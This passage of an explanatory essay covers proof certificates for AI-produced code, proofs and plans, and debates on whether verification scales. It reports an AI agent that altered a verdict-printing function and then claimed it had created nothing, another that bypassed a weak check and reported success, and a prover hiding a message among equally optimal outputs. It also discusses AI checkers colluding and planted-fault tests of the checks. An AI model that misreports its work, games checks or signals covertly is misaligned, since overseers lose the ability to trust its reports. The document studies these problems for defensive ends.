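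Comparing the new checkers with existing tools exposed defects in three proof checkers and five solvers:

- **Proof checkers.** Lrat-check, lrat-trim and drat-trim all accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. Two of them did not fully confirm that the cited clauses justified a step, and drat-trim misread some numbers in the input.
- **Solvers with wrong answers.** Z3, clasp, Boolector and Bitwuzla each called some satisfiable problems unsatisfiable. None of these defects affected the queries that Philipp certified.
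- **A solver that proved the wrong claim.** Sundance, a new SMT solver, ignored some commands in its input. It then produced a valid proof about a different problem.

Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted Sundance's proof because every step was correct, but the proof was about the wrong problem. A checker can catch this error only if it reads the original problem itself and confirms that the proof is about that problem. The parser that reads the problem therefore still has to be trusted.

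The project had trouble with its own parsers as well. The parser for bit-level arithmetic has no second version to compare it with. When a reviewer planted 18 faults in it, the agents' own tests missed 15, three of which could have led to false results. In one of those three, the parser read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 faults.

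The last stage of Verus's translation has its own validator, and six rounds of review examined the rules behind it. Four rounds found errors, although the validator had reported complete success every time. In one of those four, a reviewing agent showed that two programs split the same text into words differently, so a false query could pass both the validator and the checker.

The earlier stages, which read the Rust program, must still be trusted. Philipp knows of three bugs in them that let Verus approve a false claim about a program. These bugs make Verus send the solver the wrong formula, and certificates cannot expose them because that formula is unsatisfiable.

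### Planted faults

Philipp also tested the project's defences with planted faults. The table shows how many got past the automatic checks in the first run:

| Planted fault | Cases | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a false claim | 5 | 0 |
| Tampering with the translation | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a specification after review | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 |
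| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers and the translation validator stopped every attack. All the failures were in the ordinary software that enforces the project's rules. For example, it blocked some ways of editing a reviewed specification but not others, and it could not detect empty tests.

The code that prints the verdict is especially important, because the consumer sees only its message. An earlier test showed that a checker could pass verification and still print "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The agents then proved that the checker calls the right printing function, but the function itself still has to be trusted.

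An AI agent created one of the attacks on this function. Philipp had first asked agents to deceive the checks, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. One agent changed the printing function before it stopped, but said in its final report that it had created nothing.

After repairs, the checks stopped every planted fault. Philipp warns that this result covers only attacks someone had thought of. The software that enforces the rules also runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could disable it.

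No automatic check can stop an attack that the specification allows. The specification for the LRAT checker requires only soundness. A checker that secretly sent its input to someone else would satisfy it, and so would one that rejected valid certificates on a hidden signal. Philipp did not build such a checker, but the theorem does not rule one out. Someone reading the specification has to notice the omission.

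### Statements that don't match the claim

The mistake of allowing 0 in the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to catch because the resulting statement was false and had no proof. A mismatch between a paper and its formal proof can be harder to notice.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the accompanying Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees checked Lean code with a paper could easily assume that the main theorem has been checked.

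To find such a mismatch, someone has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. For the classification of finite simple groups, the file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code. A reader can skip most of that code, but the definitions run to about 5,600 lines and still take an expert a long time to read.

Buzzard thinks a proof is by far the best evidence that this statement is right. The theorem states that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a definition were too narrow and excluded a real group, the theorem would be false, and nobody could prove it. But if a definition were too broad, the list would contain extra entries and the theorem could still be true. So a proof rules out some mistakes in the definitions but not others.

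Testing a specification on small cases can help reveal mistakes in it. Philipp's specification for answer-set programming defines which solutions a program should have. Isabelle calculated the solutions of 958 small programs directly from this definition, and they all matched those of an existing solver. Official standards can contain errors too. In the standard for SMT solvers, Philipp found a misplaced bracket and a definition that, read literally, gives different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs.

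### Proofs that don't match the paper

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof, which confirmed the claim but not the written proof.

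They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version uses a different argument that needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. Another estimate, about pressure, has a different formula and proof in Lean.

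Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Someone who only needs that theorem can ignore the differences between the paper and the code. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives cannot rely on Lean, which has checked only the version with m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

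They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This limit applies to a method that must work for every possible text, so a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its translation, as they did.

### Which parts grow with the output

A one-line theorem and the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can rely on the same kernel, axioms, compiler and hardware. The parsers and the translation depend on the programming language or certificate format, and grow only when someone adds a feature. Because so many certificates share these parts, verifying them or building second versions is worth years of work. A mistake in them can also undermine every certificate that relies on them, which is why the Lean kernel bug mattered even though only one known false proof had used it.

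The specification grows with what the output has to do. Philipp's three Rust checkers give a rough idea of how fast. For each one, a person has to review the original Isabelle specification and a copy written for Verus:

| Checker | Specification in Isabelle (lines) | Copy for Verus (lines) | Rust code and proofs (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRAT | 26 | 276 | 7,677 |
| Answer-set programming | 150 | 1,151 | 33,660 |
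| SMT | 489 | 1,111 | 45,908 |

In each case, the material to review is about 4% of the Rust code. That saves a lot of reading, but if the same proportion held for a million lines, someone would still have to review about 40,000 lines. Three checkers from one project are too few to establish a general rule.

A specification can stay short if it requires less. Anthropic's no-crash proofs, for example, use essentially the same requirement for a small library and a large one. Shared definitions also leave less to read, because once experts have checked a definition and added it to Mathlib, later theorems can use it without another review. A specification for a plan also includes a world model, which grows because it has to describe everything in the environment that could affect whether the plan works.

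## Certificates for plans and actions in the world

A program's specification can refer only to its inputs and outputs. With a plan, the consumer cares about what happens when someone carries it out, so the proof has to use a world model, which is a formal description of the environment, such as a road, a patient or a power grid. The theorem states that if the world behaves as model M describes, carrying out plan P keeps property S true. The checker can confirm that S follows from M and P, but not that M is accurate.

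Certificates that no plan exists, or that a plan is optimal, also depend on the model matching the world. The robot that was proved unable to reach the parcel in the locked room might succeed if the real room had an open window that the model left out.

### A stopping-distance certificate

Suppose an AI system plans how a delivery van should drive along an empty road.

- **World model M.** The speedometer is accurate. Obstacles don't move, and the sensors detect each one before it is less than 60 metres away. The brakes take effect at most half a second after detection, and then reduce the van's speed by at least 5 metres per second every second.
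- **Plan P.** Drive at no more than 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and brake fully as soon as the sensors detect an obstacle.
- **Property S.** The van never hits an obstacle.

The proof has three steps:

1. Before the brakes take effect, the van travels at most 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres.
2. A vehicle that brakes from speed v at a steady rate a travels v²/2a before it stops. Here that is 400/10 = 40 metres, and harder braking only shortens it.
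3. The total is at most 50 metres, so the van stops at least 10 metres short of the obstacle.

Suppose the road is wet, and a test shows that the brakes slow the van by only 3 metres per second every second. The van would need about 77 metres to stop, and it would hit an obstacle 60 metres away at 36 km/h. The checker would still accept the certificate, because S follows from M and P. But the test shows that M is false, so the theorem no longer applies to this van on this road.

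A false assumption doesn't always lead to an accident. The proof leaves a margin of 10 metres, so the same argument works for any braking rate above 4. A careful consumer would ask the prover to assume only a rate above 4, because a theorem with weaker assumptions covers more roads. The other numbers in M need measuring too. In fog, the sensors might not detect an obstacle until it was 45 metres away, and then even braking at the assumed rate would not stop the vehicle in time.

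### Rules that an authority publishes

Some decisions need little or no world model, because the question is whether an output follows a written rule. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a framework for these cases they call "proof-carrying output". A named authority publishes a decidable rule, meaning that a program can always check it and answer yes or no. The program applies the rule to the signed inputs and the AI system's output together, and the output complies if the answer is yes.

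The person or company that wants to use the output then follows four steps:

1. Independent validators check a proof that the output complies. The proof is written in Rocq or, for behaviour over time, uses temporal logic.
2. The user makes a cryptographic commitment to the query, the rule, the output, the proof, the validator's version and the time, and records it on a ledger that allows additions but no changes.
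3. The user acts on the output.
4. If an auditor asks, the user reveals the proof.

The commitment works like a sealed, dated envelope. Nobody can read the contents from the ledger, and the user can't replace them later. After an accident or a tax dispute, a company can't deny what its AI system advised or invent a better justification. Avni and colleagues point out that a formal proof alone does not give this assurance, since it could be written after the event.

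They built working versions for three kinds of decision:

- **Tax.** Tax law already consists largely of rules about numbers. Suppose the tax is 20% of income above £12,000. For an income of £30,000, a proof can establish that the tax is £3,600. But if the taxpayer really earned £40,000 and the employer signed a payslip with the wrong figure, the proof is still valid and the tax is £2,000 too low.
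- **Driving.** Signal temporal logic can express rules about quantities that change over time, such as "whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below 20 metres, it is back above 20 within three seconds". A checker can apply such a rule to a planned route before the journey, but whether the car will follow that route depends on a world model.
- **Recommendations.** A transparency rule could require, for example, a label on every item that a seller has paid to promote. Compliance with that rule would not make the recommendations good ones.

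Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs and the correctness of the rule itself. Rules can refer to every item in a finite list but not to every whole number, and a temporal rule has to cover a fixed period. To make proofs easier to write, Avni and colleagues suggest that regulators publish small language models trained on standard scenarios and their proofs. As with any other prover, nobody would have to trust these models.

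Gabbay's cryptographic certificates for agents' actions also do not show that the specification is the right one. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), institutions sign the facts used as inputs to a decision. A fixed policy determines from those facts whether the agent may act, and a third party can later check the signatures and repeat the decision. As with signed software, the consumer still has to trust the signer.

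### The guaranteed safe AI design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious design for any AI system whose mistakes could do serious harm. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification in that model. The AI system can remain a black box.

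Engineers can write the world model by hand for something like an aircraft controller. For more complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate models that experts then audit. Their most ambitious option is a model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. One system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it. The model of people can list everything a person might do without giving probabilities, in which case the proof must cover every action listed.

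People can sometimes write a specification for a whole system even when no one can write one for its parts. For example, nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anything" can be made precise.

The guarantee can take several forms:

- **A proof that the specification always holds** in the world model. The van's certificate is of this kind.
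- **A proven limit on the probability of failure**, such as "the chance of overheating is at most 1%".
- **An estimate that approaches a correct limit** as the computer runs for longer. This is weaker, because the estimate may still be wrong when the computer stops.

A certificate for a probability can be as short as one for a certainty. Suppose a robot is clearing snow from a large flat roof and starts ten steps from the edge. Because of the ice, each move takes it one step nearer the edge with probability ⅓ and one step further away with probability ⅔. The certificate is the function V = (½)ᵏ, where k is the number of steps to the edge. The checker confirms three facts:

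1. V is never negative, and it is 1 at the edge.
2. V does not rise on average. A step towards the edge doubles it and a step away halves it, so its average after one move is ⅓ × 2V + ⅔ × ½V = V.
3. At the start, V is (½)¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

If the robot had a 1% chance of ever reaching the edge, the average value of V would have to rise to at least 0.01, because V is 1 there. The average never rises above 1/1,024, so the chance of a fall is at most 1/1,024, however long the robot works. In systems that involve chance, V is the counterpart of a barrier function, and mathematicians call it a supermartingale. The limit depends heavily on the measured probability of a slip. If the robot actually slips towards the edge 40% of the time instead of 33%, the chance of a fall is about 1 in 58, nearly 18 times the certified limit.

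For complicated systems, a prover can train a neural network to serve as V. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann considers such "neural certificates" promising for cases like a power grid controlled by a neural network, where an ordinary proof may be too hard to find. The checker still has to confirm that the trained function meets the conditions everywhere, not just at the points used in training.

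Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a controller takes ten steps a second and ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99% for ten seconds, 94% for a minute and only about 3% for an hour. The real risk may be far lower, since most wrong predictions don't cause accidents, but this argument cannot establish that. To guarantee 99% for an hour, ε would have to be about 1 in 3.6 million, and someone would have to justify that figure with evidence from outside the proof.

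### Dickson's objection

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that world models will be too poor to support strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software.

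Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, the prover would need to simulate the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and the body has about 36 trillion cells.

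Even a perfect model would need data about the starting conditions. Dickson notes that mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in a footnote, noting that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone. Misinformation, like harmful advice, lacks an exact definition, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

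Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden defects or altered parts. Users cannot even inspect a system they access over the internet. Proof-carrying outputs avoid part of this difficulty because the consumer has the plan and can check the certificate against it, but the van's actual brakes must still match their description in M.

### Replies to the objection

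Several supporters of guaranteed safe AI answer that they want to prove much narrower properties. A reader commenting on Dickson's post points out that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. A machine could meet this specification by checking each order against a list of those pathogens, and the proof would need no model of the human body. But this would offer no protection against new pathogens.

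Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. His priority is infrastructure that a defined class of attackers provably cannot break, for example by stealing a cryptographic key. Another commenter accepted that a program can carry a proof of its own behaviour, but doubted that it could carry a proof that it will never harm anything else. A series of ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found.

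A narrow proof can also be one part of a wider safety argument. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* suggests treating failures of sensors and mechanical parts as inputs to the safety model, with rates that engineers measure. For the van, testing might show that the sensors miss an obstacle at most once in 100,000 encounters and that the brakes fall short at most once in 100,000. If the rest of M is correct, the proof rules out any other cause of collision, so the chance of a collision is at most 2 in 100,000 per encounter.

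**Cautious bounds.** In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann argues that a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is less precise than one that predicts 43.2, but more likely to be right. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. The van's certificate, for instance, uses a minimum braking rate, without details about the tyres' rubber.

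But cautious assumptions limit which plans can be proved safe. To cover icy roads, M might have to assume a braking rate of only 1, and the van could then drive at no more than about 10 metres per second, half its previous speed. Human behaviour can vary so widely that a model allowing for all of it supports no useful proof. If M allows any pedestrian to jump in front of the van at any moment, no plan that involves driving past a pavement can be proved safe. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct a cautious model of human psychology, which a proof that an AI system will not manipulate people would seem to require. Susceptibility to persuasion has no unit that engineers could measure and round down, as they can with braking.

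**Monitoring.** A system can also check its assumptions while it carries out the plan. Ammann describes pairing an unverified advanced controller with a simple backup. The checker only has to confirm, for a short time ahead, that the backup could still take over and bring the system to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller's whole plan is safe.

Suppose the van is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 75 metres away, and the backup controller can only brake. If the AI system proposes holding this speed for another half-second, the checker allows it, because the van would then be 65 metres from the lorry and need 50 metres to stop. If it proposes speeding up steadily to 24 metres per second over that half-second, the checker refuses and the backup controller brakes, because the van would then be 64 metres away and need 72 metres to stop. Short guarantees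 like these also reduce the problem of errors building up over thousands of steps.

The checker in this example still relies on the assumed braking rate, so a separate monitor has to compare that assumption with measurements. If the van slows less than expected during gentle braking, the monitor can impose a lower speed limit. But if the first sign of ice is a failed emergency stop, the monitor detects the error too late. Some actions also have no safe state to return to, unlike driving, where the van can stop at the roadside. No backup controller can recall a message that thousands of people have read or a virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

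A sceptic in the comments on the same post called the claim that useful cautious models are feasible "risible". The sceptic also thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This second point overlooks that the theorem is conditional. The proof establishes only what follows if M is true, so monitoring is still useful for detecting evidence that M has stopped being true.

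Dickson also expects formal methods to make cars and drones safer, partly through runtime proofs about the vehicles' approximate models. The remaining disagreement mainly concerns harms caused through effects on human bodies, minds and societies. For these harms, the replies describe narrower properties but give no example of a model good enough to support a strong guarantee.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

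The largest public attempt to put the design into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only outputs with a mathematical guarantee. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding to develop methods for providing these guarantees.

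The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, so funding a special team to train AI for this work no longer made sense. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

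ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives as one reason for the change that companies released powerful models through general-purpose chat services, although the programme had hoped to offer its gatekeeper as a safer alternative. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that international agreement to require gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason is evidence that certificates for physical plans cannot work, but the programme will now test them less than it first planned.

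ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The programme ends in late 2027. The first round of physical projects is running to completion, and ARIA highlights one on medicine supply chains. That team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how supply chains work, and begun to develop tools with industrial partners. ARIA does not report that any of the projects has yet put a plan with a certificate into operation.

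Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that formal methods can protect real machines. Its verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attempts to hack the systems that used them, one of them a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered the helicopter's software and did not try to predict how it would fly.

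## Whether the arrangement holds as provers grow more capable

Human experts wrote the proofs for seL4, the microkernel that helped to protect the HACMS helicopter. AI systems now write far longer proofs in much less time, and Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this progress works in the consumer's favour. Their argument has three premises:

1. Proofs are hard to find but cheap to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking time grows only in proportion to it.
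2. A check does not depend on the prover's motives or intelligence, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false statement.
3. A more capable prover can prove more claims, including some whose proofs are too complex for people to find.

If all three are true, consumers can use more of what AI systems produce without having to trust those systems more. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes language models as well suited to this role because they can keep proposing proofs while a checker rejects the bad ones.

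Tegmark and Omohundro add that nothing weaker than proof is enough. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable attacker may find it. They want powerful hardware to run only code that comes with a proof that it meets agreed standards. They would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, and have people write the specifications with AI's help.

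They expect that most of this code would not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using neural networks to discover algorithms and then having AI rewrite those algorithms as verified software. If an expert invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, he says, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the expert at the controls. He conjectures that more intelligent systems can write down a larger share of what they know. Cats, for example, can't write code, but people can turn a modest part of their knowledge into programs. He also reports that AI's success rate at proving existing code correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

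Comparing cats with people gives only weak evidence of a trend, and people still can't write down how they recognise a face. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI system may need human-level general intelligence to turn all its knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. Training a network also involves running it, so hardware that ran only proven code could not train one unless the training program came with a proof covering everything the network might do.

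The second premise also depends on the checker being sound. An honest prover will probably never trigger an obscure bug in the kernel, but a malicious one will look for it, and is more likely to find it the more capable it is. The same ability helps defenders, who have already used AI to find kernel bugs and to prove a kernel consistent.

### How fast the cost of checking grows

Checking a proof can take too much computation even when it takes far less than finding the proof. In a simple model, the computation needed for checking is proportional to the certificate's length. The prover's capability affects this amount only by changing which outputs it attempts and which certificates it writes.

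The proof for the fuzz-test binary has 33 lines per machine instruction. If that ratio holds, a program ten times larger needs a proof ten times longer, which takes ten times as long to check. But if each added component doubles the length of the certificate, 40 components multiply it by 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², and a check that took one second at the start would take about 35,000 years. A checker a thousand times faster could handle only ten more components in the same time.

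| What the certificate has to show | How its length grows |
|---|---|
| A program has no crashes or memory errors | Usually in proportion to the code |
| Secret data does not reach public outputs | In proportion to the code if labels are enough |
| A plan reaches its goal in the world model | In proportion to the plan |
| A program does everything it should | In proportion to the code if its parts have separate proofs, otherwise with no general limit |
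| A system never reaches a bad state | Slowly if a simple invariant exists, otherwise it may double with each component |
| No solution, or no better one, exists | May double with each variable |
| A neural network's label is stable | In proportion to the network if simple ranges are enough, otherwise it may double with each unit |
| Advice is harmless | No certificate, because there is no formal specification |

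A more capable prover can sometimes keep a certificate from doubling in length by spotting a pattern, such as "the counter is even", that replaces a long list of cases. But it can't write a certificate shorter than the shortest one the proof system allows.

Splitting a problem into parts also makes proofs easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that searching for two proofs of length n takes about 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ attempts, while searching for one of length 2n takes about 2²ⁿ. If n is 20, splitting reduces the search from about a trillion attempts to about two million. The certificate also stays manageable, as long as the proof of each part relies only on a short statement of what the other parts do.

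### Plans that people could not have made

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he thinks that no AI output can be both checkable by people and powerful enough to matter. He considers "pivotal acts", actions big enough to save the world from dangerous AI. If people can't already perform such an act, he argues, an AI system's plan for it must use facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out all of its consequences. If they could, he argues, the AI system would be much weaker than people in that field.

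Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics that nobody had discovered yet.

A checker doesn't have to understand the output, which answers part of this objection. It could confirm an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to prove for more than 160 years. But that proof would need no world model, while a proof about a physical machine would. A thirteenth-century world model would not include the relation between a gas's pressure and its temperature, so nobody could use it to prove that an air conditioner cools a room. The inventor could add the missing law, but the consumer would then have to decide whether to believe it. One gas law is fairly easy to test, but a plan that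 relied on thousands of unfamiliar facts about human psychology would be much harder to check.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as by advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risks of unaligned AI.

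Some smaller contributions are also easier to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with computer security, where a specification could require that nobody get access without valid credentials. The disagreement is therefore about whether enough useful work fits specifications and world models that people can judge. Yudkowsky and Christiano both argue from general experience, and neither offers a measurement that would settle it.

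Yudkowsky also warns that if one AI system checks another's work, the two may cooperate against people. A kernel cannot do this because it only applies fixed rules, but the risk remains if a consumer relies on an AI system to review the specification or the world model.

### Whether checking is easier than making

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general principle behind Christiano's reply. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample: anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

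One commenter answers that the program's author should supply a proof that it halts, and that the consumer can send back any program whose proof is too hard to check. Proof-carrying code uses the same arrangement. Another commenter points out that multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard. This check also becomes quick if whoever multiplied the primes supplies them with a Pratt certificate for each.

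Wentworth's other objection is harder to answer. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues that most household goods have flaws that buyers don't notice and that manufacturers therefore have little reason to fix. For example, a badly placed screen can make someone's neck ache hours later, and they may never connect the two. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate safety work to AI, because they don't know what to look for.

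He applies this to proofs as well. If an AI system gave him a proof that a particular fridge best served his own long-term values, he could not verify it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. A kernel could confirm every step, but that would not help him judge the assumptions.

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that checking a product only has to be easier than making it. Checking whether a chair is comfortable takes less work than building one, so people benefit from buying chairs even if some have hidden flaws. This is a good reason to delegate when an undetected flaw would do little harm. Wentworth answers that in AI safety, delegation fails if even one property is both essential for survival and hard to verify.

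He also says that writing a formal specification usually takes at least as much work as writing the code. How the two compare depends on the program. A sorting program needs the same two-part specification however complicated its method is, and in Philipp's checkers the material to review came to about 4% of the Rust code. But someone with only a vague idea of what they want an app to do may find the specification harder to write than a first version of the app.

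### One specification for a whole class of tasks

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (2026) offers a way to avoid writing a specification for each program. The project translated all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq to Lean. People wrote one tool that generates a specification for each translation from the Rocq original. An AI system had to supply the translation and a proof that it was equivalent to the original. The grader rejected even correct translations if the proof failed.

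AI models completed 97% of the statements without help. Six very hard statements blocked the rest, and a person spent about 15 hours solving those six. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 years to do everything by hand.

Splitting up the work also helped in this project. When a model tried to translate a statement along with the earlier ones it depended on, each additional dependency cut the number of successes to about a third, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. The models did much better when they received finished translations of the earlier statements and had to translate only the new one.

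Theorem Labs claims that human oversight can stay constant no matter how many programs AI produces. The claim holds for tasks that change a program's form but not its behaviour, such as translating it, making it faster or reorganising it. Here the old program is the specification, so any bugs in it carry over to the new one. People also need to write a specification only once if it applies to every program, such as "it never crashes".

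A new feature has no old version to match. Theorem Labs argues that much new work in large codebases transforms existing features, but a textbook translation does not test that claim. The hardest statements took 15 hours, so a fixed amount of specification work does not guarantee a fixed amount of human work overall.

Sharing a specification also means that one mistake in it can affect everything that relies on it. Theorem Labs had to define two statements as equivalent only if a proof of either can be turned into a proof of the other and the parts of the statements also correspond. The first condition alone is a natural definition, but it makes all true statements equivalent, so a prover could translate "my compiler is correct" as "true". If Theorem Labs had missed this problem, all 1,276 specifications would have had the same loophole.

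### Work that has no specification

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These are their first results, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

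A proof could certify a theorem in a research paper, but it couldn't show that the question was worth asking or that the experiments were a fair test. If that gap persists, better provers will certify more of the work that people can specify, but consumers will still need other ways to judge the rest.

It is not always obvious which tasks are easy to verify. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses a website like Instagram as an example of something that takes years to build but that anyone can quickly check. A visitor can see whether photos load and messages arrive, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, and unsafe storage is the kind of hidden flaw that worries Wentworth.

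### Harm that a specification allows

Even when people can specify the work, an output can meet the specification and still do harm. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One routine for encoding data in post-quantum cryptography was correct for only one set of parameters. Another, which derives cryptographic keys, contained a transposition error but passed every proof. In a third case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

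A malicious prover can search for such gaps, which an honest one finds by accident, and greater capability makes the search more effective. A specification can leave room for harm even when it contains no mistake. Suppose a consumer asks for the cheapest delivery schedule, and the company has 20 pairs of identical vans. The two vans in each pair can swap routes at no cost, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) equally cheap schedules. By choosing among them, the prover could hide a 20-bit message, enough for a four-letter word. The proof of optimality would be valid whichever schedule it chose.

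The consumer could prevent this by demanding whichever of the cheapest schedules comes first alphabetically, so that only one output is acceptable. But the prover would then have to show that no schedule earlier in that order is equally cheap, and proofs that something does not exist can be very long. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could still do if it were limited to tasks where people can verify that an answer is both correct and unique.

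The more general remedy is to put more effort into specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to help people notice missing requirements, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends testing specifications, including with fuzzers. These methods can close known gaps, but they cannot prove that a specification includes everything its author cares about.

### Developers who skip the proof

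Requiring proofs may put careful developers at a disadvantage. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) calls finding proofs a central bottleneck in producing verified code. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed three months to translate the textbook and another two and a half years to prove the translations correct. A competitor who skipped the proofs would have finished in about a tenth of the time. AI reduces the work in both parts, but the proofs still take computing power that a competitor could use for something else.

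Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI company achieves little by refusing to run a dangerous system if another company runs a similar one two years later.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose regulation. A developer would have to prove that an AI system meets safety standards, just as a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a new drug, and powerful hardware would not run a system without that proof. No developer could then gain by skipping the proof. However, this would work only if hardware makers everywhere complied, and Ammann thinks international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

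*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that proofs can be worth the effort they take. In the project it describes, one person directed a group of AI models that made 2,087 sets of changes in 37 days, and no incorrect proof entered the record. One person could manage this because the kernel checked the proofs, so that person could concentrate on the statements and the design, where the errors were. The paper limits this conclusion to cases where AI produces work quickly and cheaply but makes mistakes.

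The argument is convincing for a developer who would otherwise have to review everything by hand, but not for one who reviews nothing, particularly if failures harm other people.

### What a missing proof means

An output may lack a certificate because the claim is false, or because the claim is true but its proof is too hard to find or too long to check. The prover may also have deliberately withheld a proof it could have supplied.

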